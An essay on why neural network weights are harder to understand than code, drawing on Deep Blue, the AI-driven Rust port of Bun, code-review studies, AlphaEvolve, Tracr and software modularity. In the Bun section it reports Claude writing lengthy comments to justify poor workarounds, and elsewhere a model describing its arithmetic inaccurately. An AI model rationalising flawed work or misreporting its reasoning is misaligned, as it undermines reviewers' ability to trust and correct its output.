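Deep Blue is a useful test of how much authors know about their program while they are still present and paying attention. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast its builders with biochemists who suspect that some protein plays a part in Parkinson's disease. They say the builders knew the full meaning of every number, both those in the program and those it generated as it ran, and could have predicted "with some confidence" how changing a number would change the program's behaviour.

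A chess program of this type looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. In its simplest form this is a weighted sum:

```
score = a₁ × f₁ + a₂ × f₂ + a₃ × f₃ + ...
```

Each f measures some property of the position that the programmers have defined, such as how many pawns ahead the machine is, and each a is the weight for that property. Here are two positions that a machine could reach by different moves, with invented weights:

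```
                        weight   after move A   after move B
pawns ahead               100          1              0
exposure of own king      −45          2              0
score                                 10              0
```

Move A wins a pawn but exposes the king. It scores 100 − 90 = 10, so the machine chooses it over move B. If a programmer lowers the weight for a pawn to 85, A scores −5 and the machine chooses B. Any chess player can understand what the two weights mean, regardless of who or what set the values 100 and −45.

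People did not choose all such values. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, list a complex evaluation function among the reasons for its success. They set most of the function's weights by hand, but automatic tuning contributed too. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, was also tuned this way. Anantharaman, who was on its team, describes tuning a software version of its evaluation function to match the moves of human masters as often as possible.

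In 1988 the team started from Campbell's guesses for about a hundred weights. A tuning program then adjusted them to favour the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games, by minimising a squared error, as the two-weight network does. It also adjusted whole tables, such as the one that sets the bonus for advancing a pawn. This produced some strange curves, in which Campbell recognised rules of thumb about chess that nobody had put in.

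So the builders knew what those numbers meant, but one of them had to work out afterwards why they had the values they did. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about meaning, because people had defined what every weight multiplied. In a neural network with many layers, most weights multiply numbers that other trained weights helped produce, and nobody has defined what those numbers stand for.

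Their claim that the effect of a change can be predicted "with some confidence" may be about right for changing one number in a chess program, but too strong for changing a hundred at once. The arithmetic above shows exactly how changing a single weight affects a score, but the effect on play is harder to foresee. As tuning brought Deep Thought's choices closer to the grandmasters', the program played slightly better but more erratically. Its scores for good and bad moves also drew closer together, and the team had to add a correction.

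Knowing what every number means also doesn't fully explain why the machine played a given move. The choice between A and B is easy to follow because it involves only two positions, whereas Deep Blue compared an enormous number of them, many moves ahead. Its builders could have usefully summarised a choice by reporting the line of play it expected and the score at the end, but the full reason includes how all the alternatives came out worse. There is a comparable problem in astrophysics, where physicists use simulations of hot plasma to study Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that these simulations are opaque even though people wrote them, in the sense that modellers are unsure why they work when they do.

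### A microprocessor without its designers' account

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as though nobody had explained it. A small team designed the chip over a few years, and engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors to the adders and registers that add and store numbers. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate it. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation, recorded what every transistor did, and applied standard neuroscience methods.

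One method was to disable the transistors one at a time and check whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who concluded from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors, as one might, would be badly wrong. A second method found transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the last dot on the screen, though none of those shown in the paper was directly connected with brightness. Another analysis picked out real signals, including the chip's clock, but Jonas and Kording thought it added little to their understanding of how the chip processes information.

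Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring, a perfect recording and the freedom to experiment, but they still didn't arrive at the account that electrical engineering students learn. They blame the methods, and say that if they had known the chip has adders, they could have searched for them. An engineer who had never spoken to the designers would know that processors have adders. She would also want to run small programs that exercise one operation at a time, whereas the experiment used only three games. The methods lacked general knowledge of how people design processors, which doesn't have to come from the chip's own designers. Goedecke relies on similar knowledge when he takes over an abandoned program. Researchers who study a network can record and experiment as freely as Jonas and Kording could, but they have no comparable textbook on what gradient descent tends to produce, and can't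 assume that the network contains anything like an adder.

### What people do intend for a network

People choose a network's architecture, loss, training data and hyperparameters. The hyperparameters include the step size, the number of examples in each step and the method for choosing starting weights (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). If the trained network does badly on examples that were not in its training data, researchers adjust the settings and train again. Some companies also publish documents that describe how their chatbots should behave.

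All this gives a standard for errors in the network as a whole, but not in its individual weights. A language model that calls 9.11 larger than 9.9 is wrong, because its users and makers want the true answer. No weight in it is wrong, because the designers had intentions for the tables of weights but not for the individual entries. The nearest a weight can come to being wrong is to differ from the value that training gave it, for instance in a damaged copy of the file.

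The standards can conflict even for the whole network. The loss usually measures how well a language model predicts text, but its developers also want it to tell the truth. If the training text contained enough dates and version numbers in which 9.11 comes after 9.9, the answer that 9.11 is larger might be a good prediction and a false statement. This resembles the function that matches a mistaken description, except that an engineer could also ask which line of the function carries out the mistaken instruction.

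For some purposes, a standard for the whole system is enough. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that a learned method is reliable without examining how it works inside, if other methods independently check its results. Where astronomers have such checks, they have little need to push for interpretable methods. They would learn from a failed check that something was wrong, but not what had caused the failure.

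### Why the weights took their values

A weight does have a causal history, which in principle can be as complete for a large network as it was for the 0.6 in the two-weight network, if the developers keep the code, the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Stein and Raidl argue that even this much access doesn't bring understanding. They use "learning opacity" to mean a lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and of the phenomena that result, which is a different problem from not knowing why the finished network gives a particular answer. They also quote a narrower notion from Søgaard, "training-opacity", which is closer to the question here. It means that experts who inspect the weights cannot say how the training data led to them.

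One source of the difficulty is feedback between the weights, which even the two-weight network has. In the earlier example both weights started at 0.5, and the first step moved w₁ up to 0.55. Suppose w₂ had started at 0.9 instead:

```
output      0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 2     = 2.3
slope, w1   (2.3 − 2) × 1         = 0.3
new w1      0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3       = 0.47
```

The training example and the starting value of w₁ are the same, but w₁ now moves down. In a large network, each step for each weight may depend on the current values of all the others, which are also changing, so nobody can explain one weight's history without considering the others.

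Training is also sensitive to how researchers choose the starting weights, which they usually draw at random from a probability distribution. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which networks differed by up to 12% in test error when researchers changed only the parameters of that distribution. In another experiment, training succeeded with one choice and failed with a similar one. They acknowledge that whether these changes are small is partly a matter of judgement. In a further experiment they cite, changing one training image too slightly for people to see reversed the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

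Stein and Raidl note that the training algorithm describes exactly how the weights change, but researchers often can't anticipate, even roughly, how a change to the starting weights or the data will turn out before they run the training. They suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because removing its sources would change how networks learn. That seems possible but unproven, since a sensitive process can still have regularities that a better theory would predict. Their argument concerns networks that learn from labelled examples, and most of the experiments they cite involve images.

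A better theory of training would still not supply an author's reason. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) observes that researchers who have identified a mechanism inside a network often don't understand why or how it developed. If they could say which examples had pushed a certain weight up and by how much, they would know what caused its value. The programmer who put `int` in the decimal function can say that he thought the digits after the point formed a whole number, and a colleague can tell him that they don't. Naur thought that justifications of this kind always rest in the end on the programmer's intuition, but other people can still check the reasons he gives before reaching that point, and correct the line. Even a complete record of training would not give them a claim of this kind to check.

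## Does the difference in authorship survive code that no person wrote?

Unlike the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the decimal function has an author and is easy to read. Authorship and readability usually go together, so comparing ordinary programs with ordinary networks can't show whether one explains the other. Source code that no person wrote now exists, as do weights that a person designed. If weights are hard to understand because they lack an author, that code should be hard to understand too, and the designed weights should be easy.

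### How much code AI systems write

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure deserves some caution because Anthropic is measuring the work of its own product. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier figure of 90%, which news articles had attributed to Amodei, was probably not true at the time. The share is lower elsewhere. A study in *Science*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub.

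An engineer still asks for this code and usually decides whether to accept it, but no person chooses the individual lines.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is an unusually large and well-documented example. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he wrote the first version himself in a year, in a language called Zig. It grew to 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and kept suffering from memory errors, many of which the compiler for another language, Rust, would have rejected. In May 2026 he used an unreleased Claude model to translate all of it into Rust, which took 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there.)

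Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he had up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read much of the code beside the original, but when something went wrong he generally changed the instructions instead of editing the code by hand. He merged the result once it passed Bun's existing tests. Later, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the new version is in wide use.

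Sumner says that to him and his team, the new code feels very similar to the old. That isn't surprising, because the translation kept the original's structure, most of its names and even its comments. In one place, both versions have the same comment about why TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, allows an import to share a name with something else in the file. The explanation begins with "Presumably", so it was already a guess in the original.

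The port is therefore a weaker test of authorship than its size suggests. No person wrote the Rust code, but people had already made nearly all the decisions about how Bun works. The port does show that engineers can read code that no person typed.

Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but mean different things. For example, Zig's `assert`, which checks that an expression is true, evaluates that expression in every version of the program, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of the version that users receive. One such expression also added a file to a list, so the released program never added the file.

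### Code with few human readers

Sumner knew Bun better than anyone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary case, a medium-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. It measures output in pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit for approval, and covers 196,212 of them from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

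People also reviewed less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which such a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share examined by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The data can't show whether the developers who submitted changes read them carefully, so the company may have some code that no person wrote or read.

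The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that this measure would miss many defects and any difficulty in maintaining the code. They also found that adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories (separately stored codebases) created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was about 12%, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Old code may depend on reasons that nobody wrote down, which would make it harder for a model to change. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

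### Who understands code that a model wrote?

People know code better if they wrote it themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one small programming task alone and another with a language model. The participants then looked for errors the experimenter had planted in both solutions, and in a solution to a third task that they hadn't seen.

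| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with a language model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The largest gap is between code participants had worked on, with or without a model, and code that was new to them. A model had written the unseen solutions to two of the three tasks, so this gap can't be due only to whether a human or a machine wrote the code. Memory explains much of it. Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in code they had produced with the model. One participant said human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen code as an example, but a model had written it.

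In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect among 54 computer science students who built a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code. The agent's users did the initial task faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code, which they answered while seeing only a few snippets of it. Experience doesn't always prevent this. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) studied ten experienced developers, one of whom passed most of the tests with an agent's help but couldn't explain the solution.

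These experiments mostly measure what people learn by writing code, which is close to what Naur called a theory of the program. Testing whether the code itself is harder to understand requires readers who wrote neither version. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) used such readers in *Echoes of AI*, a study of 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants then extended the results without AI. Whether the earlier code had been written with AI made no significant difference to how long they took or to the quality of their code. This is the best test of the question among these studies, but it took place in late 2024, before agents that write whole changes became common, and people were still heavily involved in writing the assisted versions.

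The evidence on agents' code is mixed. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, a 2026 study of 5,027 Python files, found that over 90% of the constructs agents used were basic ones, much as in human code. But *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports that AI models solved follow-up tasks less often when building on an agent's code than on a person's. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of this gap, and the clearest clue in the code was that the agents' versions behaved slightly differently from the human ones. The study did not test human maintainers.

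Records of later changes don't settle the matter either. According to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), within 180 days bug fixes changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human ones, but could not rule out that this was because they found the AI-generated files hard to understand. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found opposite results in different projects. In one project, developers modified 17.2% of the lines that agents wrote under human supervision and 93.2% of the human lines. In another, they modified 73.3% of the supervised agents' lines and 1.3% of the human lines.

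Agents' code may therefore be somewhat harder to maintain than people's code, but that gap seems small compared with the gap between either kind of code and a table of weights, because an engineer can still work out what a line written by Claude does by reading it.

### Does a model's stated reason count as an intention?

A regression in Bun illustrates this question. Bun stores long file names in blocks of memory, and the Zig version calculated how large each block should be. In the Rust version, Claude wrote the fixed number 64 and noted in a comment that it was a stand-in until a later phase of the work supplied the proper value, but it was never replaced. The limit on the number of file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it.

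One answer is that the comment gives an engineer everything she needs. It records why the number was chosen and when it should change, so she can check whether the later phase took place and conclude that the line is wrong. She doesn't have to decide whether Claude has intentions in the way a person does, since the standard for what counts as a bug need not come from whoever wrote the line. If the developers keep the record of Claude's session, they may also have a fuller account of the plan than a human programmer would remember a year later.

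The opposite answer is that a model's stated reason is only more generated text, and may not describe what produced the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one, but its activations showed one pathway estimating the total while another worked out the last digit. Human programmers can also be mistaken about their own reasoning, but a new model session without the old record has no memory of writing the code. It has to infer the reason from the code, as a new engineer would, and may do this badly, since *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) finds that agents can struggle to understand code.

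Sumner met the problem during the port, when Claude began adding suspiciously long comments to explain why its workarounds were acceptable. He treated these explanations as evidence that the code was bad. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the comments stopped.

An engineer who wants to know whether a line of model-written code is right can use a reason from any source, because she checks it against the code and the facts. If she wants to know why the model produced that line, the model's explanation is weak evidence without independent support.

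Missing reasons are a practical problem in either case. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, calls the lack of clearly stated goals, constraints and rationale in a software project "intent debt". The blog post *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* warns that if a model rewrites a component from scratch, the team loses the weeks of guidance that shaped the old version, which were more valuable than the code. Another post on the same blog, *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, gives the example of the internet company Cloudflare, which used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular web framework, in a week. Within days, people found several critical security holes in the new version, including some that the makers of Next.js had already fixed in theirs.

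### Programs found by search

A search can produce readable code without any person or model having a good reason for the final version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such search, AlphaEvolve, in a 2025 white paper. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores each candidate. Language models propose edits, and the system runs and scores the edited programs, then uses the better ones as starting points for more edits. A model may have had a reason for an edit, but the system keeps the edit because the edited program scored well.

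One result was a rule for placing jobs on the machines in Google's data centres. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The system prefers machines with higher scores:

```
score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

c = 0.5, m = 0.5      −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)       = −3
c = 0.8, m = 0.2      −(0.8 + 0.2 + 4 + 0.25)    = −5.25
```

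A reader can work out a reason for the last two terms with a little algebra. Their sum is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up processor capacity and memory evenly. This avoids leaving a machine with plenty of memory but no processor capacity. It is harder to say why all four terms should count equally, except that this version scored well. Google reports that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, and that its engineers preferred it to a rule from deep reinforcement learning partly because they could interpret and debug it.

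AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is much less readable. AlphaEvolve developed a search program that found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this general kind, from 1969, needed 49. The new method consists of three tables of 768 numbers each. Anyone can prove it correct by checking 4,096 equations, but the check doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. A table of numbers can therefore be fully trustworthy without anyone understanding it if people can state exactly what it should do, but nobody has a comparable set of equations for a chatbot.

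Search doesn't guarantee readable code, as Creel's example of genetic programming showed. No person chose the steps in AlphaEvolve's programs either, but the programs are probably easier to read because its language models learned from code that people wrote, and so tend to propose edits in a familiar style.

### A circuit without a designer

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran a search that was not guided by any such habits. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. He used a chip whose cells and connections can be set by software, and limited the search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells.

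Thompson started with 50 random settings. He loaded each onto the real chip and measured how well its output separated the tones, then bred new settings by recombining the better ones and making random changes. After several thousand generations, the circuit did the task almost perfectly. It had no clock, the regular signal engineers normally use to keep the cells in step, although its cells reacted in billionths of a second and one cycle of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second.

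To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs at fixed values. Fixing most of the 100 made no difference. But the circuit worked less well when he fixed some of the others, including a few with no chain of connections to the output. Thompson suggested that these few might affect their neighbours physically, for instance through the shared power supply. The circuit also performed less well in a different part of the same chip, although the chip's cells are nominally identical.

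This circuit contained no neural network and was not made by gradient descent. With only 100 cells, it was far smaller than the processor that Jonas and Kording studied. The processor's designers had to reason about its parts, so they made each part respond only to its proper inputs. Thompson's search scored circuits only on their behaviour, so it did not penalise them for relying on side effects. Thompson and Paul Layzell explained much of the circuit in 1999, but only after a long investigation using many techniques.

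The lack of a designer did make this circuit harder to understand, though indirectly. A wiring diagram normally shows which parts of a circuit can affect which others. Nobody had kept this circuit to that convention, so even its complete wiring diagram did not show every interaction that mattered.

### Weights that somebody wrote

The reverse case is a network whose weights do have an author. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. One example program counts how often each token occurs, and another sorts a list. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the list of numbers that passes between the network's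 layers, and sets the weights so that the layers carry out the program's steps. An engineer can trace any weight to the step it serves.

Lindner and colleagues wanted networks with known workings for testing interpretability methods, and others soon used them for this. Conmy and colleagues (2023) checked an automatic method for finding a network's important connections against compiled examples. TracrBench (2024) added more programs, some of them written by language models. InterpBench (2024) instead trained networks to follow a known structure, because compiled weights look unlike those that ordinary training produces. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen went from network to program. They restricted a transformer during training so that they could convert it into a readable Python program. Training set the details, but people had chosen a form they could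 read, as they also do when they train sparse networks, in which most weights are zero.

An author isn't enough to make weights readable, as a very small network shows. Suppose someone designs one to compare two decimals, a and b, by subtracting the second from the first. A positive output means that a is larger. The designer stores a in h₁ and b in h₂, and then subtracts. Someone else mixes the two stored values and adjusts the final weights to compensate:

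```
designed     h1 = a                  h2 = b
             output = h1 − h2

scrambled    h1 = 0.6a + 0.8b        h2 = −0.8a + 0.6b
             output = −0.2 × h1 − 1.4 × h2
```

Both versions give 0.79 for 9.9 and 9.11, and they agree on every other pair. The program has the same author, who can still explain it, but neither −0.2 nor −1.4 means anything on its own. A reader could undo the mixing here with a few lines of algebra. If an engineer mixed the shared list of numbers in a Tracr network in the same way, a reader with only the weights would have a much harder problem. In related work, Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to squeeze a compiled network's variables into fewer places than variables. The variables then overlapped, although a person had written the program.

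These cases suggest that trained weights are hard to understand mostly because of their form, and that the lack of an author matters mainly because it affects that form. People who have to check their own work tend to name its parts and give each a separate job. Ordinary training doesn't require either, and neither did Thompson's search. But a language model that has learned from human code can write code with both, which is why engineers can read Claude's Rust even though no person wrote it.

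Authorship still matters when the code doesn't record the reason for a choice, as with the billing program's rounding rule. AI-written code also may not stay readable. If developers trained coding models only on whether their programs pass tests, they would be selecting on behaviour alone, as Thompson did, and the code might become much harder to read.

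## How far is real software built from parts that can be inspected separately?

An engineer can follow any line of Claude's Rust code, but she can't keep half a million lines in mind at once. To the extent that people understand large programs, they do it by studying one part while ignoring the insides of the others. We can estimate how much work this saves with some arithmetic.

### Counting the paths through a program

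A program branches wherever its next step depends on a condition. The decimal function has four paths, because the parts before the point may be equal or different, and in each case the function can return either number. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, estimate that ordinary programs have about one two-way branch for every ten lines. If the branches are independent, each one doubles the number of paths, so a 1,000-line program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths. By their estimate, testing one path a second would take about ten trillion times the age of the universe. Testing a billion paths a second would still take about 40 trillion years.

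The number falls enormously if the programmers divide the same 100 branches among ten modules:

```
one undivided program              2¹⁰⁰             ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰
ten separate modules               10 × 2¹⁰         = 10,240
ten modules, two of them tangled   8 × 2¹⁰ + 2²⁰    = 1,056,768
```

The figure of 10,240 assumes that the modules interact only through their interfaces. A tester can then supply a module's inputs herself, and what she learns about it will still hold when the other nine are running. If two modules can also alter each other's stored data, she has to test them together as a single module with 20 branches, which makes the total about a hundred times larger.

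A connection between modules does much less harm when everyone knows about it. If all ten modules read one shared on/off setting, the tester can run each module's checks twice, once with the setting on and once with it off, for 20,480 checks in all. So it matters whether programmers can list the connections, as well as how many there are.

Even 10,240 successful checks wouldn't prove that the modules are correct. The decimal function follows the same path for 9.25 and 9.13 as for 9.11 and 9.9, but gets only the first pair right. Engineers usually run far fewer checks. Under a structured testing guide from NIST, the American standards institute, testers exercise the outcomes of every decision independently, but not every combination. The number of tests for a module equals its cyclomatic complexity, which for simple two-way branches is the number of branches plus one. Ten modules with ten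 branches each therefore need 110 tests.

Symons and Horner consider several ways around the path problem and think none of them works in general. Programs can test other programs, but someone must then test the testing program. Model checking, in which an algorithm compares a model of the program with logical formulas, helps only if the program matches a well-behaved model. An engineer can test only the statements that affect a chosen result (a "program slice"), but Symons and Horner argue that covering every condition this way still requires testing every path.

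Symons and Horner also argue that statistics can't fill the gap, because branching violates the assumptions behind ordinary sampling. This seems too strong. If a program gives the right result on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from those its users supply, its failure rate on such inputs is very probably below 3 in 10,000, no matter how many branches it has. But random tests are unlikely to find a rare path on which the program fails, and for some products even one rare failure is unacceptable. Symons and Horner give the example of pacemakers, whose makers deliberately keep the number of paths in the software very low.

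### What should a module hide?

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described the general idea behind modularity in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building with good insulation between its rooms and only thin partitions within each room. If the temperature starts out uneven, it soon evens out within each room, but only slowly between rooms. Someone studying one room over a few minutes can ignore the others, and over several hours needs to know only their average temperatures.

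Software doesn't fit this picture exactly, because a small interaction between modules can have a large effect. A slightly warmer room has only a slight effect on the room next door, but a module that reads one number from another module once a day may fail completely if that number is wrong. Programmers therefore have to control what passes between modules as well as how much.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, gave a rule for dividing a program into modules. His example is a program that makes an index. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, so that "open the door" also appears as "the door open" and "door open the", and then sorts all the results alphabetically. The conventional design has a module for each step: reading, shifting, sorting and printing. Although each step has its own module, every module depends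 on exactly how the lines are laid out in memory.

Parnas proposed listing the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of them from the rest. In his version, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word. If the programmers later change how the characters are packed into memory, they must edit every module in the conventional design but only one in his.

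A program can have many tidy files and still lack modularity. By Parnas's criterion, the boundaries are in the right place if an engineer can change one decision without rereading the whole program. Boiten's compositionality is stricter, because it must also be possible to understand the whole program from its parts.

### Measuring how far a change can spread

MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, measured the modularity of two large programs from the dependencies between their files. One of their measures, propagation cost, is the share of all ordered pairs of files, including each file paired with itself, in which a change to the first file can reach the second. A change can reach any file that uses the changed one, directly or through other files.

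Suppose a program has four files. A uses B, B uses C, and D stands alone. A change to C can reach B, which uses it, and then A. In the tables below, a 1 means that a change to the file at the top can reach the file on the left:

```
            A uses B, B uses C        the same, but C also uses A

changed:      A  B  C  D                A  B  C  D
reaches A     1  1  1  0                1  1  1  0
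reaches B     0  1  1  0                1  1  1  0
reaches C     0  0  1  0                1  1  1  0
reaches D     0  0  0  1                0  0  0  1

              7/16 = 44%                10/16 = 63%
```

The second program has only one more link than the first, but the link closes a loop. A change to any of A, B and C can now affect the other two, so an engineer can't be sure she understands one of them until she has looked at all three.

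MacCormack and his colleagues compared the Linux operating system, which volunteers had developed in the open, with the first public version of Mozilla, a web browser that Netscape had developed privately before releasing the code in 1998. They chose versions with similar numbers of files, since a program's size can affect the measure. Linux had a propagation cost of about 5%, and Mozilla about 17%. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell to about 3%, lower than that of Linux. In a program of 1,700 files, a change to an average file could reach about 290 files at 17% and about 50 at 3%.

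Comparing two programs can't settle whether open development leads to better structure, and MacCormack and his colleagues call their results exploratory. The redesign is stronger evidence because it compares a program with an earlier version of itself. It suggests that much of the tangle in the first Mozilla came from how people built it rather than from what a web browser needs.

Propagation cost has limits as a measure of understanding. It counts the files a change could reach, even if most changes would have no effect on them. It can also miss connections. The study treated one file as using another only if the first called a function in the second, so two files that communicated only by altering the same stored value would appear independent.

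In *Hidden Structure*, Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2013) applied a related method to 1,286 releases of 17 applications. Most had what they call a core-periphery structure, with one dominant group of files that all depend on one another, like A, B and C in the second example. The size of this core varied widely, even among programs that do the same job. This suggests that a typical large program has many files that an engineer can study more or less separately, and a core that is harder to divide.

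### Mud and global variables

In *Big Ball of Mud*, a paper first presented at a conference in 1997, Foote and Yoder argued that the most common software architecture is hardly an architecture at all, but a "haphazardly structured, sprawling, sloppy, duct-tape and baling wire, spaghetti-code jungle". Distant parts of such a program share information so freely that nearly everything important is either available everywhere or duplicated.

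The Wordyard blogger (2007) expected a satire and was surprised that the paper comes close to embracing the practice. Foote and Yoder think that programmers often have good reasons for producing mud. Customers want a working product soon and can't see its internal structure, and a team may not know where the boundaries between parts should go until it has built the program once. Quick fixes then accumulate, as they did in the compiler that Naur's group A had carefully designed.

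Foote and Yoder claimed from experience that mud predominates, and did not count programs. *Hidden Structure* makes their claim more believable, since a program with a large core has at least some of the features they describe. But a core may not be mud. Its files may depend on one another because the job requires it, and a careful team can document them and test them as a unit.

Shared data was an issue in an Oklahoma court case about a 2005 Toyota Camry that accelerated and crashed, killing a passenger. In October 2013, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, software experts for the plaintiffs, told the jury that the car's throttle-control program had more than 10,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of a program can read or change. Koopman said that the ideal number was zero and that a handful might be acceptable in practice. Barr also testified that the function that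 calculated the throttle angle had a cyclomatic complexity of over 100, and that he regarded anything over 50 as untestable.

Global variables undermine the calculation that reduced 2¹⁰⁰ paths to 10,240 checks. Each global variable a module reads is an additional input, even if the module's interface doesn't list it. A module with ten branches that also reads 20 shared on/off values has up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations to check. If other parts of the program can change those values while the module is running, the tester must also consider when the changes happen.

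The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash. NASA engineers, who had examined its throttle electronics for the American government, reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic flaw capable of causing such accidents. The testimony is therefore better evidence of how the program was organised than of why the car crashed. It came from one side's experts, but it suggests that a large manufacturer could sell a safety-critical program whose parts were hard to test separately, even though programmers had known for decades about the dangers of shared data.

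### Can anyone take a climate model apart?

Programmers might have avoided most of Toyota's global variables, but a program is harder to divide when the thing it describes doesn't divide neatly either. A climate model has modules for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and so on, which exchange results continually as the simulation runs. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this makes it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to understand such a model by analysing its parts. They also argue that when its results disagree with observations, scientists can't tell which assumption caused the mismatch, so they have to accept or reject the model as a whole.

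Lenhard and Winsberg give several causes. One is fuzzy modularity, in which the modules influence one another so much that nobody can define clean interfaces between them. Another is kludges, the local fixes that also concern Creel. A third, which they call generative entrenchment, is that models inherit features from their predecessors that have become hard to change because so much else depends on them.

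Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the erosion of modularity*, argues that simulation methods themselves make models less modular. For example, clouds are too small for a global model to calculate individually, so modellers replace them with a simplified formula that contains adjustable numbers. They then tune these numbers so that the whole model matches observations better.

Suppose the cloud formula makes the simulated planet 2 degrees too warm, and modellers have unknowingly tuned the ocean module to make it 2 degrees too cold:

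```
                          clouds   ocean   total error
before                      +2      −2          0
cloud formula corrected      0      −2         −2
```

Correcting the cloud formula makes the model's results worse. A scientist who looked only at the total might reject the better formula, or add a new kludge to bring the temperature back up. Tuning has connected the modules through their errors, even though they may be in separate files with well-defined interfaces.

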